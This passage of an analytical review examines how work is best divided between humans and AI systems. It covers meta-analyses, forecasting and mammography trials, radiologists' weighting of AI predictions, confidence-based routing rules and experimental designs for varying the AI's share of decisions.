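Participants judging the hotel reviews would have been more accurate if they had copied the AI every time, as would Dell'Acqua's recruiters who had the better AI. Randomly assigning 78 percent of the reviews to the AI and the rest to unaided humans would have given the same 69 percent accuracy. Random assignment could not have produced the 90 percent accuracy on birds, so people must have recognised some of the cases in which the AI's answer was better than their own.

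Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. There may also be a simpler reason. People who are better than the AI can match the better of the two by ignoring it, but people who are worse can do so only by giving up their own judgment. If most people lean towards their own opinion, they will lose little when they are better than the AI and a lot when they are worse.

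The result also depended on the type of task. Combining humans and AI led to a loss of 0.27 compared with the better of the two alone when the task was to choose between fixed options, and a gain of 0.19 when it was to create something open-ended, such as a text or an image. The gain was not significantly different from zero, but the difference between the two types of task was significant. A loan decision is a choice between fixed options.

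### Does dividing the labour help?

Combinations did better when the human and the AI divided the work, for instance by handling different sub-tasks. In the 2026 analysis, dividing the work was associated with a larger gain over humans alone (p = 0.005) and a better result compared with whichever of the two did better alone (p = 0.031). This is the finding closest to the question of how much each should contribute.

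Vaccaro and colleagues rightly don't treat the link as causal. They looked at one feature of the experiments at a time, although the features overlap. If researchers mostly divide the labour in writing tasks and mostly give advice in diagnosis tasks, a difference between writing and diagnosis will look like an effect of dividing the labour. Researchers may also divide a task only when they already know which parts suit the machine, and that knowledge could explain the better results. The team also tested many features without correcting for their number, so some of the low p-values could be due to chance.

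The 2024 analysis found no significant effect of dividing the labour, but it had little chance of detecting one because only 3 of its experiments gave humans and AI separate sub-tasks in advance. The average effect in those experiments was g = 0.22, with an interval from −0.42 to 0.87. Both analyses also recorded only whether humans and AI divided the work, not how much each did, so even if the effect were causal, they couldn't show whether the AI should do 20 percent of the work or 80 percent.

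### Almost all of it is advice

Humans made the final decision in more than 95 percent of the systems in the 2024 data. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) classifies the systems in the same studies by how automated they were. Of the 370 effect sizes, 283 came from systems that offered one solution, 85 from systems that offered several, and only 2 from systems that carried out their solution unless the human vetoed it. Nearly all the evidence is therefore at levels 2 to 4 of Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale. All of the evidence comes from laboratory and online experiments.

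The average loss of 0.23 therefore applies to one arrangement, in which an AI advises and a person decides. It may not be a fair measure of even that arrangement, because the typical experiment gave participants 30 cases in a single session and never told them the right answers, so they had little chance to learn when the AI was reliable. Berger and colleagues estimate a synergy of +0.12 with feedback on outcomes and −0.17 without it. The interval for the difference ran from −0.01 to +0.69. Among systems that explained their advice, the estimates were +0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without.

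Only ten of the studies provided feedback, and none varied it within an experiment, so other differences between the studies could explain the pattern. If feedback does help, loan officers at a real bank would get less of it than laboratory participants could, because a loan takes months or years to default and the bank never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

### Zero, two or six steps of a forecast

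A few studies varied how the work was divided between humans and AI. *Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration in Prediction* (Revilla, Saenz and colleagues, 2023) describes a field experiment at a large consumer goods maker that sells through one of China's biggest online retailers. The firm forecast demand for 1,888 products in six steps. In one step, the system weighed the firm's forecast against the retailer's.

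The researchers assigned each product at random to one of three arrangements and kept it there for 50 weeks. The AI handled all six steps alone for 873 products. For 746, human forecasters could also intervene in the two main steps, and for 269 they could intervene in all six. The table shows the average forecast error as a proportion of actual demand, so lower is better. Products counted as new if they had been on sale for less than six months.

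| Forecast | AI alone | Humans in 2 steps | Humans in 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| New products, 2 weeks ahead | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.99 |
| New products, 13 weeks ahead | 1.05 | 0.92 | 2.23 |
| Established products, 2 weeks ahead | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.55 |
| Established products, 13 weeks ahead | 1.59 | 1.35 | 0.78 |

Every arrangement has the lowest error in at least one row, although for new products the small differences between the AI alone and humans in two steps were not significant. Revilla and colleagues argue that forecasters can spot unusual changes in a product with a long sales history, but mistake noise for a trend when there is little data.

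An average over all products would have hidden this. New products made up 27 percent of the total, so the overall 13-week errors would be about 1.44, 1.23 and 1.17. A manager who saw only those averages would involve people in every step, which would more than double the error for new products.

The experiment has no group of products that people forecast alone, so it can show whether human involvement improves on the AI but not whether the combination beats both people and AI working alone. The researchers also capped the six-step group because of the extra work, which left perhaps 70 new products in it. They analysed only the final week, in April 2020, when the pandemic had disrupted ordinary demand. The 13-week results need particular care because part of the paper's description of that measure would fit a ratio of forecast to actual demand, for which 1 would be perfect and 0.78 would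 not be the best score.

### One radiologist or two

The largest test of dividing the work differently between humans and AI comes from breast cancer screening. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram in Sweden's programme. In the MASAI trial, an AI scored each examination for risk from 1 to 10. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, one radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

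The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to this procedure or to standard reading. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results, and *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* gives the detection rates. Interval cancers are those that screening missed and doctors diagnosed between screening rounds or within two years of a woman's last screening. Sensitivity is the proportion of cancers that screening caught, and specificity is the proportion of women without cancer whom it cleared.

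| | With AI | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found by screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that radiologists' reading work fell by 44 percent. That is close to the 50 percent the programme would have saved by having only one radiologist read each scan.

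The trial mainly aimed to show that using AI would not increase interval cancers by more than 20 percent. The rate with AI was 0.88 times the standard rate, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the trial met its aim but did not establish a reduction. Even with 100,000 participants, there were only 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the standard group, so such rare errors are hard to study.

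The increase in sensitivity was significant, but it came mostly from finding more cancers at screening. If interval cancers had stayed at 1.76 per 1,000 while detections rose to 6.4, sensitivity would still have reached 78.4 percent. Screening can also find cancers that would never have caused harm, but most of the additional cancers detected were small, invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes, which the European panel takes as a sign of real benefit.

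MASAI is strong evidence that this procedure can replace double reading, but weaker evidence about the division of work, because the trial changed two things at once. It removed the second reader from most cases and showed the remaining reader the AI's marks on suspicious areas. Adding a group in which two radiologists read every scan with the AI's marks would have separated the effects. The trial also had no AI-alone arm and tested only one cutoff for using a second reader, so it compares two points and does not show how results vary with the AI's share of the work. A trial launched in England in November 2026 should provide more evidence. It is due to involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

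### Seven levels of intervention

Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *AutoResearchClaw*, compared more levels of human involvement than either of those studies. Their system takes a research idea through 23 stages, from a literature search to a finished paper. They ran it on ten machine-learning topics in seven modes that differed in where it received expert guidance. Each paper was scored for quality from 1 to 10 and counted as accepted if it scored 5 or more. The published acceptance rates leave out failed runs, so the last column converts them into the number of accepted papers from all ten topics.

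| Mode | Stages with intervention | Valid papers | Average quality of valid papers | Accepted papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-Auto | 0 | 8 | 4.03 | 2 |
| Pre-Experiment | 3 early stages | 8 | 4.28 | 3 |
| Post-Experiment | 3 late stages | 6 | 5.08 | 3 |
| Gate-Only | 3 spread out | 10 | 5.03 | 5 |
| CoPilot | 6 key stages | 8 | 7.27 | 7 |
| Thorough | 8 | 7 | 4.86 | 3 |
| Step-by-Step | 23 | 10 | 5.19 | 5 |

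Human guidance at about a quarter of the stages produced the best results, and guidance at every stage did worse. Liu and colleagues conclude that well-placed interventions beat both full autonomy and constant supervision. Placement seems to matter, since three modes with the same number of interventions produced different results. Early guidance made the experiments feasible, and late guidance kept the papers' claims in line with the data.

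However, no human took part. The interventions were scripted, so the experiment compares the amount and timing of expert input but leaves out the boredom or carelessness of a real researcher who has to approve 23 stages. The numbers of interventions also differ between the results table (6 for CoPilot and 23 for Step-by-Step) and the text (19 and 29).

Chance could also explain much of the pattern, since each mode had one run per topic and the system's output varies from run to run. In a separate test, taking the best of three runs raised Full-Auto's average quality to 5.62, above every mode in the table except CoPilot. Even the gap between seven accepted papers and two falls just short of significance on a simple test (p = 0.07). Each mode received the same guidance at the stages it covered, so Step-by-Step should have included everything CoPilot got. Liu and colleagues think the extra approvals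 added noise, but it isn't obvious why an approval without any content would lower the score by two points.

### Why good advice may not help

The studies that varied the division don't explain why people so often fail to benefit from a machine that is better than they are. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) investigated why by asking 227 professional radiologists to estimate the probability that patients had various medical conditions. The radiologists always saw a chest X-ray. The experiment varied whether they also saw an AI's predictions and whether they saw the patient's clinical history, such as symptoms and laboratory results, which the AI did not use. Every radiologist either worked with all four combinations or, in one version of the experiment, read each patient's X-ray first without the AI's predictions and then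 with them.

There were no definitive tests, so the researchers measured accuracy by agreement with five experienced chest specialists. By this standard, the AI was more accurate than 78 percent of the radiologists. Seeing the clinical history brought radiologists' estimates 4 percent closer to the specialists' verdict, though some of that gain may be because the specialists had seen it too. Seeing the AI's predictions made no significant difference to radiologists' accuracy on average, and they took 4 percent longer when they had them.

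The AI's predictions moved the radiologists' estimates 18 percent closer to its own. Average accuracy did not change because the gains and losses cancelled out. Predictions helped when the AI was confident that a condition was absent and hurt when it was unsure. They also helped radiologists who had been uncertain and hurt those who had been correctly confident that nothing was wrong.

To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model of how radiologists update their beliefs:

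log-odds with AI = *b* × AI's evidence + *d* × log-odds without AI

The odds are the probability that the patient has the condition divided by the probability that they do not. The AI's evidence is the logarithm of the factor by which its prediction should multiply those odds. A perfect reasoner would have *b* and *d* both equal to 1 and count only the part of the AI's evidence that the X-ray had not already supplied. The estimates were 0.26 for *b* and 0.88 for *d*, so radiologists gave the AI far too little weight compared with their own opinion. In the best-fitting model, they also treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same image.

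An invented example shows how the second mistake can distort a diagnosis. Suppose that 10 percent of patients have a condition, and that a radiologist who sees a shadow on the X-ray puts the probability at 50 percent. The AI's prediction is 30 percent. If that prediction is based on the same shadow but gives it less weight, the radiologist should lower the estimate. But 30 percent is well above the usual 10, so a radiologist who treats the prediction as separate evidence will count it in favour of the condition. With a *b* of 0.26, the estimate rises to 59 percent. Giving the AI full weight without correcting the double counting would raise it to 79 percent, so telling radiologists to trust the AI more could make their estimates worse.

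The AI was an academic model from 2019, and a newer one would probably give uncertain predictions less often. But people could still make the same mistake with a better system, because it comes from how they combine two assessments of the same evidence. A loan officer who reads an applicant's file and then sees a score calculated from that file would also be prone to it.

Agarwal and colleagues used their data to work out who should decide each case, given the AI's prediction and the cost of radiologists' time. Most cases were best left to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone, and few to a radiologist who could see the AI's prediction. Many more cases would go to a radiologist with AI if radiologists correctly combined the prediction with their own judgment.

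## Can the best split be predicted without testing every split?

A bank that divides applications between an AI and its officers has too many possible arrangements to test them all. It can send the AI any fraction of the applications, choose that fraction in many ways, and show its officers all, some or none of the AI's predictions on the rest. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, propose measuring a single curve and using it to calculate how well the other arrangements would do. The August 2026 version of their paper reports a two-round test of this idea.

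### One curve in place of many experiments

Suppose an AI predicts the probability *x* that each loan applicant will repay. The method requires these predictions to be calibrated, so that, for example, 70 percent of the applicants with a prediction of 0.7 repay. An AI that decides alone approves the loan when *x* is above 0.5, so its chance of being right is *x* or 1 − *x*, whichever is larger. It is right 95 percent of the time when *x* is 0.95, and also when *x* is 0.05.

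*V*(*x*) is the probability that a person who sees the AI's prediction *x* decides correctly. Researchers can estimate it by showing people the AI's predictions on cases with known answers and recording how often the people decide correctly at each value of *x*. The AI should decide the cases in which its chance of being right is higher than *V*(*x*), and people should decide the others.

In an invented example, the bank sorts its applications into three groups by the AI's confidence:

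| Share of applications | AI alone is right | Officers who see its prediction are right |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 95% | 90% |
| 35% | 80% | 79% |
| 25% | 55% | 70% |

If the AI takes only the first group, expected accuracy is 0.40 × 95 + 0.35 × 79 + 0.25 × 70, or 83.2 percent. The same sum gives a whole response curve:

| Applications the AI decides | Machine share | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
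| None | 0% | 81.2% |
| A random half of the first group | 20% | 82.2% |
| The first group | 40% | 83.2% |
| The first two groups | 75% | 83.5% |
| All | 100% | 79.8% |

The best machine share, 75 percent, results from how accurate the officers and the AI are in each group, whereas in an experiment on shares, researchers would assign the share as a treatment. The curve is nearly flat between 40 and 75 percent. If the bank had other reasons to keep the middle group with its officers, doing so would add between three and four errors per 1,000 applications.

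The curve can also predict how accurate people will be if they aren't told the AI's exact prediction. Suppose the prediction is 0.5 for half of the officers' cases and 0.9 for the other half, and the bank tells the officers only the average, 0.7. Their expected accuracy is then *V*(0.7). If the curve is convex, or bowl-shaped, the average of *V*(0.5) and *V*(0.9) is at least as high as *V*(0.7), so officers do at least as well with the exact predictions. If confident predictions made people careless enough, the curve could bulge upwards in places, and hiding some information would improve accuracy.

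### What the method assumes

These calculations require a person's accuracy to depend only on the probability that the AI's message conveys, not on the message's wording or the spread of predictions behind an average. For example, an officer who sees a prediction of exactly 0.7 must be right as often as one who knows only that the prediction was 0.5 or 0.9 with equal probability.

People don't have to be rational for this to hold. They can distrust the AI, overrate themselves or make less effort when it is confident, as long as they react the same way whenever they see the same *x*. The method therefore needs no model of how people weigh evidence, unlike the analysis of the radiology experiment.

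The assumption usually fails when the human and the AI rely on the same evidence. In the extreme case, an officer's own estimate always equals the AI's. If the AI predicts 0.5, the officer's estimate is also 0.5, and the officer is right half the time. If the officer is told only that the prediction was either 0 or 1, each equally likely, the message still conveys a probability of 0.5. But the officer's own estimate is also 0 or 1, so the decision is always right.

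Some rules rely less on the assumption than others. When officers see the exact prediction for every case they decide, researchers have already measured their accuracy at that prediction and need only assume it stays the same once the AI takes over the other cases. Nobody has measured how accurate people are under rules that hide or merge predictions. The method also does not cover arrangements in which the human judges first and a formula combines the two judgments, such as weighted averages or votes.

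### Five rules for checking facts

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky registered the plan for their experiment in July 2024 (*A Sufficient Statistic for Designing and Evaluating Human-AI Collaboration*, 2024). The first round would estimate *V*(*x*), and the second would test rules derived from it. In August, between the rounds, they amended the plan to fix the cutoffs for each rule, so they could not adjust them to fit the second-round results. They also changed the planned test from four rules with ten statements each to five rules with eight statements each.

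In the first round, 1,501 people in the United States each judged whether 30 statements based on Wikipedia were true. They saw a calibrated prediction from GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, which had no internet access. Participants could search the web, earned 35 cents for each correct answer, and learned the right answer after each statement.

Participants were right 73.5 percent of the time, and the AI alone would have been right 73.3 percent, but their accuracy differed widely depending on the AI's prediction. When the AI put the probability that a statement was true below 0.33 or above 0.69, people would have been right more often if they had followed it. At a prediction of 0.5, people were right 62 percent of the time, while the AI alone would have done no better than chance. The estimated curve was roughly convex, so the calculation implied that people should see the exact prediction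 whenever they decided.

In the second round, 2,000 new participants judged eight statements under each of five rules, in random order. The table compares their results with the first-round predictions.

| Who decides | What people see | Predicted | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| People from 0.33 to 0.69, AI the rest | The AI's prediction | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| People from 0.40 to 0.67, AI the rest | Only the average for their cases | 74.8% | 74.7% |
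| People, every case | The AI's prediction | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People, every case | One of three levels | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| People, every case | Only the overall share of true statements | 67.3% | 68.9% |

The method correctly predicted that the two rules with routing would do best and that people without any predictions would do worst. Every figure it predicted was within 1.6 percentage points of the actual result. The third row repeats the first round, so its 1.2-point miss comes from differences between the rounds and doesn't count against the assumption. The miss in the last row does count against it. Agarwal and colleagues think this miss arose because statements that were easy for the AI were also slightly easier for people.

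The match in the first two rows is close partly because the researchers used the AI's known accuracy in both columns for the statements it decided, so only the prediction for the human decisions could be wrong. Under the first rule, people decided a little under half of the statements, so an error of two points in their predicted accuracy would have changed the total by only about 0.9 points.

The three-level rule is a harder test. Agarwal and colleagues used the first-round curve to predict that people would be right 73 percent of the time when they saw the lowest level and 79 percent when they saw the highest. The actual figures were 73 and 78 percent. People who saw no AI predictions had been right on only 61 and 74 percent of the same kinds of statements, so their unaided accuracy would have been a poor guide to these results.

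### Why assistance added so little

When people decided every case, seeing the AI's predictions raised their accuracy by about 3.5 points. When the AI decided the cases it was confident about, showing people its predictions on the rest added only 0.2 points, which was not statistically significant. The estimate was precise enough that a gain of more than one point is unlikely.

The shape of the curve explains the difference. People's accuracy changed little between predictions of 0.33 and 0.69, so knowing where an uncertain case fell in that range hardly helped them. The AI's predictions were mostly useful in the cases where it was confident, and people no longer decided those. The result supports letting the AI decide the cases it is sure about and having people judge the others without its help. Compared with giving people AI assistance on every case, this reduced the average human time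 per statement by 64 percent and raised accuracy by 2.4 points.

The AI's predictions also reduced effort. People spent 44.6 seconds on a statement when they saw the prediction and 48.3 seconds when they did not, and the proportion who said they had used an outside source fell from 69 to 63 percent. In the first round, people spent about 40 percent less time when the AI gave a statement a 100 percent chance of being true than when it gave a 50 percent chance.

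Yet the loss of effort did little damage. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that it made people's own information point to the right answer only 0.1 percentage points less often overall, and 2.7 points less often when the AI was fairly sure a statement was false. Overconfidence was a bigger problem. Of the statements that first-round participants rated as certainly false, 29 percent were true. Correcting people's overconfidence in their own information would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points, compared with only 0.1 points for correcting their distrust of the AI.

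To check what they might have missed by not letting people judge first, the researchers built a statistical classifier that combined the participants' stated probabilities with the AI's. It reached 75.3 percent, barely above the 74.9 percent of the best routing rule.

### When people receive only the hard cases

Routing changes what people can infer from receiving a case. If a bank's AI automatically approves the safest applicants, an officer who knows this should be warier of the rest. The method allows for this by using *V* at the average prediction for the remaining cases. Agarwal and colleagues calculated the effect for a rule they did not test, in which the AI classified statements as true when its prediction was above 0.58 and left the rest to people. Treating human accuracy as fixed implied that people would be right on 61.2 percent of the remaining statements, while the curve implied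 65.3 percent.

A curve measured on a full mix of cases may still be wrong for someone who sees only difficult ones. Officers might tire, lose their feel for ordinary applications or take more care because every case looks doubtful. The experiment was unlikely to detect such changes because participants judged only eight statements under each rule. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) provides weak evidence that the rule itself can change how difficult cases seem. Clinicians rated case difficulty at 1.17 on a four-point scale without AI, 1.20 when they saw all its predictions and 1.27 when they saw only some. These differences are small, but a bank could check for larger ones by measuring *V*(*x*) again after its officers had spent some months on the cases the AI left them.

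A rule can also lose its benefit once people understand it. Because participants gave confident predictions too little weight, a designer might exaggerate them, for instance by showing 1 whenever the AI's prediction is 0.75 or more. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that this would raise accuracy to 74.7 percent if people kept taking the numbers at face value. Once people learned what the numbers meant, accuracy would fall to 73.3 percent, slightly lower than with unaltered predictions.

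### A new AI may need a new curve

Agarwal and colleagues used the first-round curve to predict what would happen with GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model in mid-2026, on a sample of 5,000 statements:

| | GPT-4o, no web search | GPT-5.6 Sol, web search |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides every case | 73.3% | 86.4% |
| People see its prediction and decide every case | 74.1% | 83.0% |
| Best routing rule | 75.7% | 86.7% |
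| Human share under that rule | 45.5% | 13.9% |

People would still decide roughly one statement in seven, but this would raise accuracy by less than half a percentage point over the AI alone. Requiring them to decide every statement would now lower accuracy by more than three points.

No participant saw Sol's predictions, however. The calculation assumes that people would do as well at a given *x* with Sol as with GPT-4o, as Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge. This is doubtful because when GPT-4o's prediction was uncertain, a participant could often find the answer with a web search, which the model could not run. If Sol's prediction is still uncertain after a search, the statement may be obscure or ambiguous, and another search may not settle it. Of 20 apparent errors by Sol that were checked, 12 were due to wrong or ambiguous labels in the database. If people could only guess on the statements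 where Sol's predictions were uncertain, the best human share would be close to zero. Researchers should therefore measure *V*(*x*) again whenever the AI changes substantially.

The curve also depends on which people take part. The online volunteers gave the AI's evidence a weight of 0.8 and their own a weight of 1.6, where the ideal for independent evidence is 1. They mainly overweighted their own evidence, whereas the radiologists mainly underweighted the AI's. A curve measured with volunteers may therefore predict professionals' performance poorly.

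Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, offer a theory of how shared evidence affects the best arrangement. In their model, a person and an AI estimate an unknown quantity. The overlap is the fraction of the AI's evidence that the person already has. The person knows how reliable each source is but, like the radiologists, treats the two as independent (correlation neglect). Precision is 1 divided by the variance of a source's errors. If the person's own evidence is as informative as the background knowledge they start with, the model's formulas give these thresholds:

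| Overlap | AI improves the person's estimates | AI does best alone |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | At any precision | Above 1.55 times the person's precision |
| 67% | Above 0.68 times the person's precision | Above 1.10 times the person's precision |
| 85% | Never | Above the person's precision |

At 67 percent overlap, a weak AI makes the person's decisions worse, a moderately good one helps, and a strong one should work alone. The range of AI strength in which working together is best shrinks as the overlap grows. These results assume an idealised reasoner, and the paper does not estimate overlap in any real task. By contrast, *V*(*x*) captures people's actual mistakes, including double counting, but does not explain them.

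Amin and colleagues argue that overlap stays roughly constant as AI improves, as long as the AI draws on the same information. Web search gives a model more information, so even if they are right, the curve for GPT-4o might not fit Sol.

### When confidence is a poor guide

Routing by confidence works only if an AI's confidence distinguishes its good answers from its bad ones. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), Xu, Dahmani and colleagues tested this on a wider range of problems, including expert knowledge, long documents and detecting deception. They collected answers from more than 420 people and from GPT-5-mini, chose routing thresholds using 40 percent of the questions, and tested those thresholds on the remaining 952 questions.

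The AI answered 68.9 percent of the test questions correctly, and a majority vote of the human participants was correct on 49.9 percent. The best rule for routing each question to the AI or the humans reached 69.3 percent. This gain of 0.4 points over the AI alone is about four questions, and Xu and colleagues estimated that they had only a 5.4 percent chance of detecting an effect of that size. The AI was wrong and the humans were right on 8.9 percent of questions, so perfect routing could have added at most 8.9 points to the AI's score.

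Using the AI's confidence achieved very little of that potential. On the deception tasks, confidence was no better than chance at separating the AI's right answers from its wrong ones. This can happen even if the AI is perfectly calibrated. For example, an AI that is right 69 percent of the time and reports 69 percent confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help decide which cases to send to a human.

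People can also do poorly on the cases where an AI is uncertain. On 122 test questions where the AI was least confident, it was right 37.7 percent of the time and unaided people 28.4 percent. Showing people the AI's two most likely answers raised their accuracy to 38.3 percent, with most of the gain on questions the AI had answered correctly. The participants were not experts, and experts might have done better on the specialist questions. Fact-checkers, however, had done better than the AI on its uncertain cases, so whether people should receive such cases depends on the task.

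### Limiting errors instead of maximising accuracy

A bank may care less about average accuracy than about how often its automated decisions are wrong. Cho and Sun (2026), in *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*, developed a method for limiting these errors. One AI writes an answer, a second scores it, and the first can revise it over several rounds. A release rule sets the score an answer must reach and the number of rounds allowed. Answers that pass go out without human review, and experts handle the remaining tasks.

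Before deployment, experts judge a sample of the answers that the candidate rules would release. A statistical test then approves only rules whose error rate is convincingly below the organisation's limit, correcting for the number of rules tested. The method picks the approved rule that seems to automate the most tasks, or sends everything to experts if no rule passes. With a 5 percent limit and 90 percent confidence, a single rule could pass after 45 answers without an error, because a rule that was wrong 5 percent of the time would have slightly less than a 10 percent chance of getting all 45 right.

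Cho and Sun tried this on 8,495 questions about financial reports, setting aside 1,000 for testing. With 1,000 expert judgments, the method automated an average of 2.5 percent of the test questions. With 5,000, it automated 24.2 percent, and about 1.2 percent of the released answers were wrong. A simpler rule, which released answers that scored at least 0.90 or 0.95 several times in a row, automated 77 to 87 percent of questions, but 5.7 to 8.2 percent of those answers were wrong.

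The machine share is again a result, but here it also depends on how much evidence the organisation has collected. On a harder set of questions, one rule had an error rate of 1.5 percent, yet the method approved nothing under a 5 percent limit, even with 800 expert judgments. In simulations, reducing the gap between a rule's true error rate and the limit from five percentage points to one raised the number of judgments needed from 600 to 16,300.

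Unlike the *V*(*x*) approach, this method treats expert judgment as the standard and does not measure how accurate people are on the tasks they keep. It can limit errors among automated answers without showing whether the whole system is more accurate than the AI alone. The guarantee also holds only if neither AI has changed since the experts judged its answers, so an organisation that updates either one has to collect new judgments.

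## How can an experiment vary the share and nothing else?

If a bank raises an AI's share of its lending decisions from 0 to 20 percent, the decisions may also become faster and more accurate, loan officers may have less to do, and refused applicants may find it harder to learn who is responsible. Comparing the bank before and after would measure the combined effect of all these changes. To isolate the effect of the share, a researcher has to assign it at random and keep everything else the same. Some ways of setting the share make this much easier than others.

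### Five ways to set a share

| Method | What participants see | What stays the same | What is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description in a vignette | A sentence that states the share | The case, the outcome and every other word | Nobody makes a decision |
| Fixed weights | The weights, and sometimes the AI's score | Both parties judge every case | People can exaggerate their scores to offset the AI |
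| Random routing | Only the cases they have to decide | The average difficulty of the cases | People with smaller shares do less work |
| Limit on override | The AI's recommendation and how far they may depart from it | The cases and the AI's advice | People choose how much of the limit to use |
| Random implementation | Every case, and the odds that their choice counts | The cases, the workload and the information | People with smaller shares have less reason to try |

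Vignettes cost little to run, but they show only how people judge a procedure, not how they would behave within it. Respondents may also take "20 percent" as a loose sign that a machine is involved, as they may have done in the permit experiment. A vignette can prevent this by spelling out the procedure, for instance that officers decide 80 of every 100 applications, drawn at random, and the AI decides the other 20.

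With fixed weights, an officer who knows the AI's score can cancel its effect. If the AI gives 40 and the officer wants a final score of 60, the officer can enter 65, because 0.8 × 65 + 0.2 × 40 = 60. Collecting the officer's score before revealing the AI's makes this much harder.

Random routing changes the workload along with the share. Of 100 applications, an officer with an 80 percent share reads 80 and an officer with a 20 percent share reads 20, so the second gets less practice and tires less. To keep the workload equal, the researcher can give both officers 40 applications and have the AI decide 10 others alongside the first officer and 160 alongside the second.

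Experiments on overriding algorithms often compare full freedom to override with none. In the recommendation condition of *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025), an algorithm suggested a price of 4, and participants could choose any price from 0 to 5. In the outsourcing condition, the algorithm set the price for participants who adopted it. Intermediate limits set only the maximum that people can change the algorithm's output, and Dietvorst and colleagues found that people change it less than they are allowed to.

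### Random implementation, step by step

Random implementation is the only one of these methods that gives a person a precise share of each decision without changing the task. With a 20 percent human share, it works like this:

1. The researcher records the AI's decision on every application before the experiment starts.
2. The officer learns that each of their decisions has a one-in-five chance of taking effect.
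3. The officer reads each application and decides, without seeing the AI's decision.
4. A lottery picks whose decision takes effect.
5. The officer learns the results only after the last application, so that early luck can't influence later decisions.

The odds are real, so nobody is deceived. With 50 applications, separate draws would make the officer's choice count 10 times on average, but anything from 5 to 15 would be common. To fix the number at 10, the researcher can shuffle 10 "human" cards with 40 "AI" cards and deal one to each application.

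The weakness of this design is that an officer with a small share might decide worse simply because careful reading earns them little. Suppose that careful reading raises an officer's chance of a correct decision from 70 to 90 percent, and that the officer earns $1 for each correct decision that takes effect. Careful reading is then worth 20 cents per application if the officer's choice always counts, but only 4 cents if it counts one time in five.

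To repair this, the researcher can divide the payment by the human share:

| Human share | Pay for a correct decision that counts | Expected pay for a correct decision | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $1.00 | $1.00 | $0.00 |
| 80% | $1.25 | $1.00 | $0.50 |
| 50% | $2.00 | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| 20% | $5.00 | $1.00 | $2.00 |

Careful reading is now worth 20 cents on average at every share above zero. The repair doesn't work at zero, because the choice never counts and so no payment can reward it.

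It also leaves the risk unequal, as the last column shows. Someone who makes 40 correct decisions at a 20 percent share can expect $40 but could easily earn $25 or $55, and people who dislike risk may find a one-in-five chance of $5 less motivating than a certain $1. The repair also doesn't change what is at stake for the applicant. An officer who cares about applicants still affects them only one time in five. The researcher could multiply the applicant's stake by five whenever the officer's choice counts, but then the same loan would be worth more when a human granted it. People may also feel less responsible for a choice that rarely counts, although a researcher may want to study that effect.

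Whether to use the repair depends on the question. Real officers with little influence do have less reason to try, so a bank that wants to predict their behaviour should use the version without the repair. Running both versions would show how much of the effect comes from incentives.

*Statistical Tests for Replacing Human Decision Makers with Algorithms* (2023) applied a similar lottery to diagnoses that doctors had already made. For doctors whom a statistical test had marked for replacement, the machine's decision replaced the doctor's with a set probability. Overall performance improved steadily as that probability rose from 0 to 1. Because the doctors could not adjust their effort in response to a later lottery, this is how performance should vary with the machine's share if people behave the same way at every share. A live experiment can measure how far performance departs from this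 pattern.

### What else changes with the share

| What changes | Why it changes | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The machine is right more or less often than the person | A machine matched to human accuracy |
| Information | The machine's prediction tells the person something new | The same predictions, shown or hidden in every condition |
| Time | The machine decides at once | The same number of cases and the same wait for results |
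| Effort | A smaller share makes care less worthwhile | Pay adjusted to the share |
| Number of opinions | Two parties judge the case instead of one | A second human with the same share as the machine |
| Accountability | Nobody clearly answers for mistakes | A named person who must justify every decision |

Feier and colleagues matched their algorithm's accuracy to the participants'. People who could delegate to the algorithm saw a chart of how often it had failed in trial runs, and people who could delegate to a human saw the same kind of chart for the other participants. Matching accuracy equalises the number of errors but not which puzzles they occur on. An algorithm that fails on easy puzzles may look worse than a person who fails on hard ones, even if both fail equally often.

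A stricter control changes only the label. Mok, Nanda and Anderson (2023), in *People Perceive Algorithmic Assessments as Less Fair and Trustworthy*, showed participants loan applicants with predictions of whether each would repay, attributed to either a statistical model or a human analyst. Participants rated the model as less accurate, less fair and harder to interpret, although the predictions were identical. When the predictions were biased against women, the gap tended to widen, and people judged a biased analyst about as favourably as an unbiased model.

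Researchers can also vary a confound deliberately instead of removing it. *The ABC of algorithmic aversion* (Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen, 2023) did this in three vignette experiments with 1,192 people. Each experiment crossed the decision-maker (human or algorithm) with the benefits of the decision (high or low) and the user's control over it (some or none), which gave eight groups. The results were much like those of Schaap and Bosse's later study, with little sign of a general dislike of algorithms.

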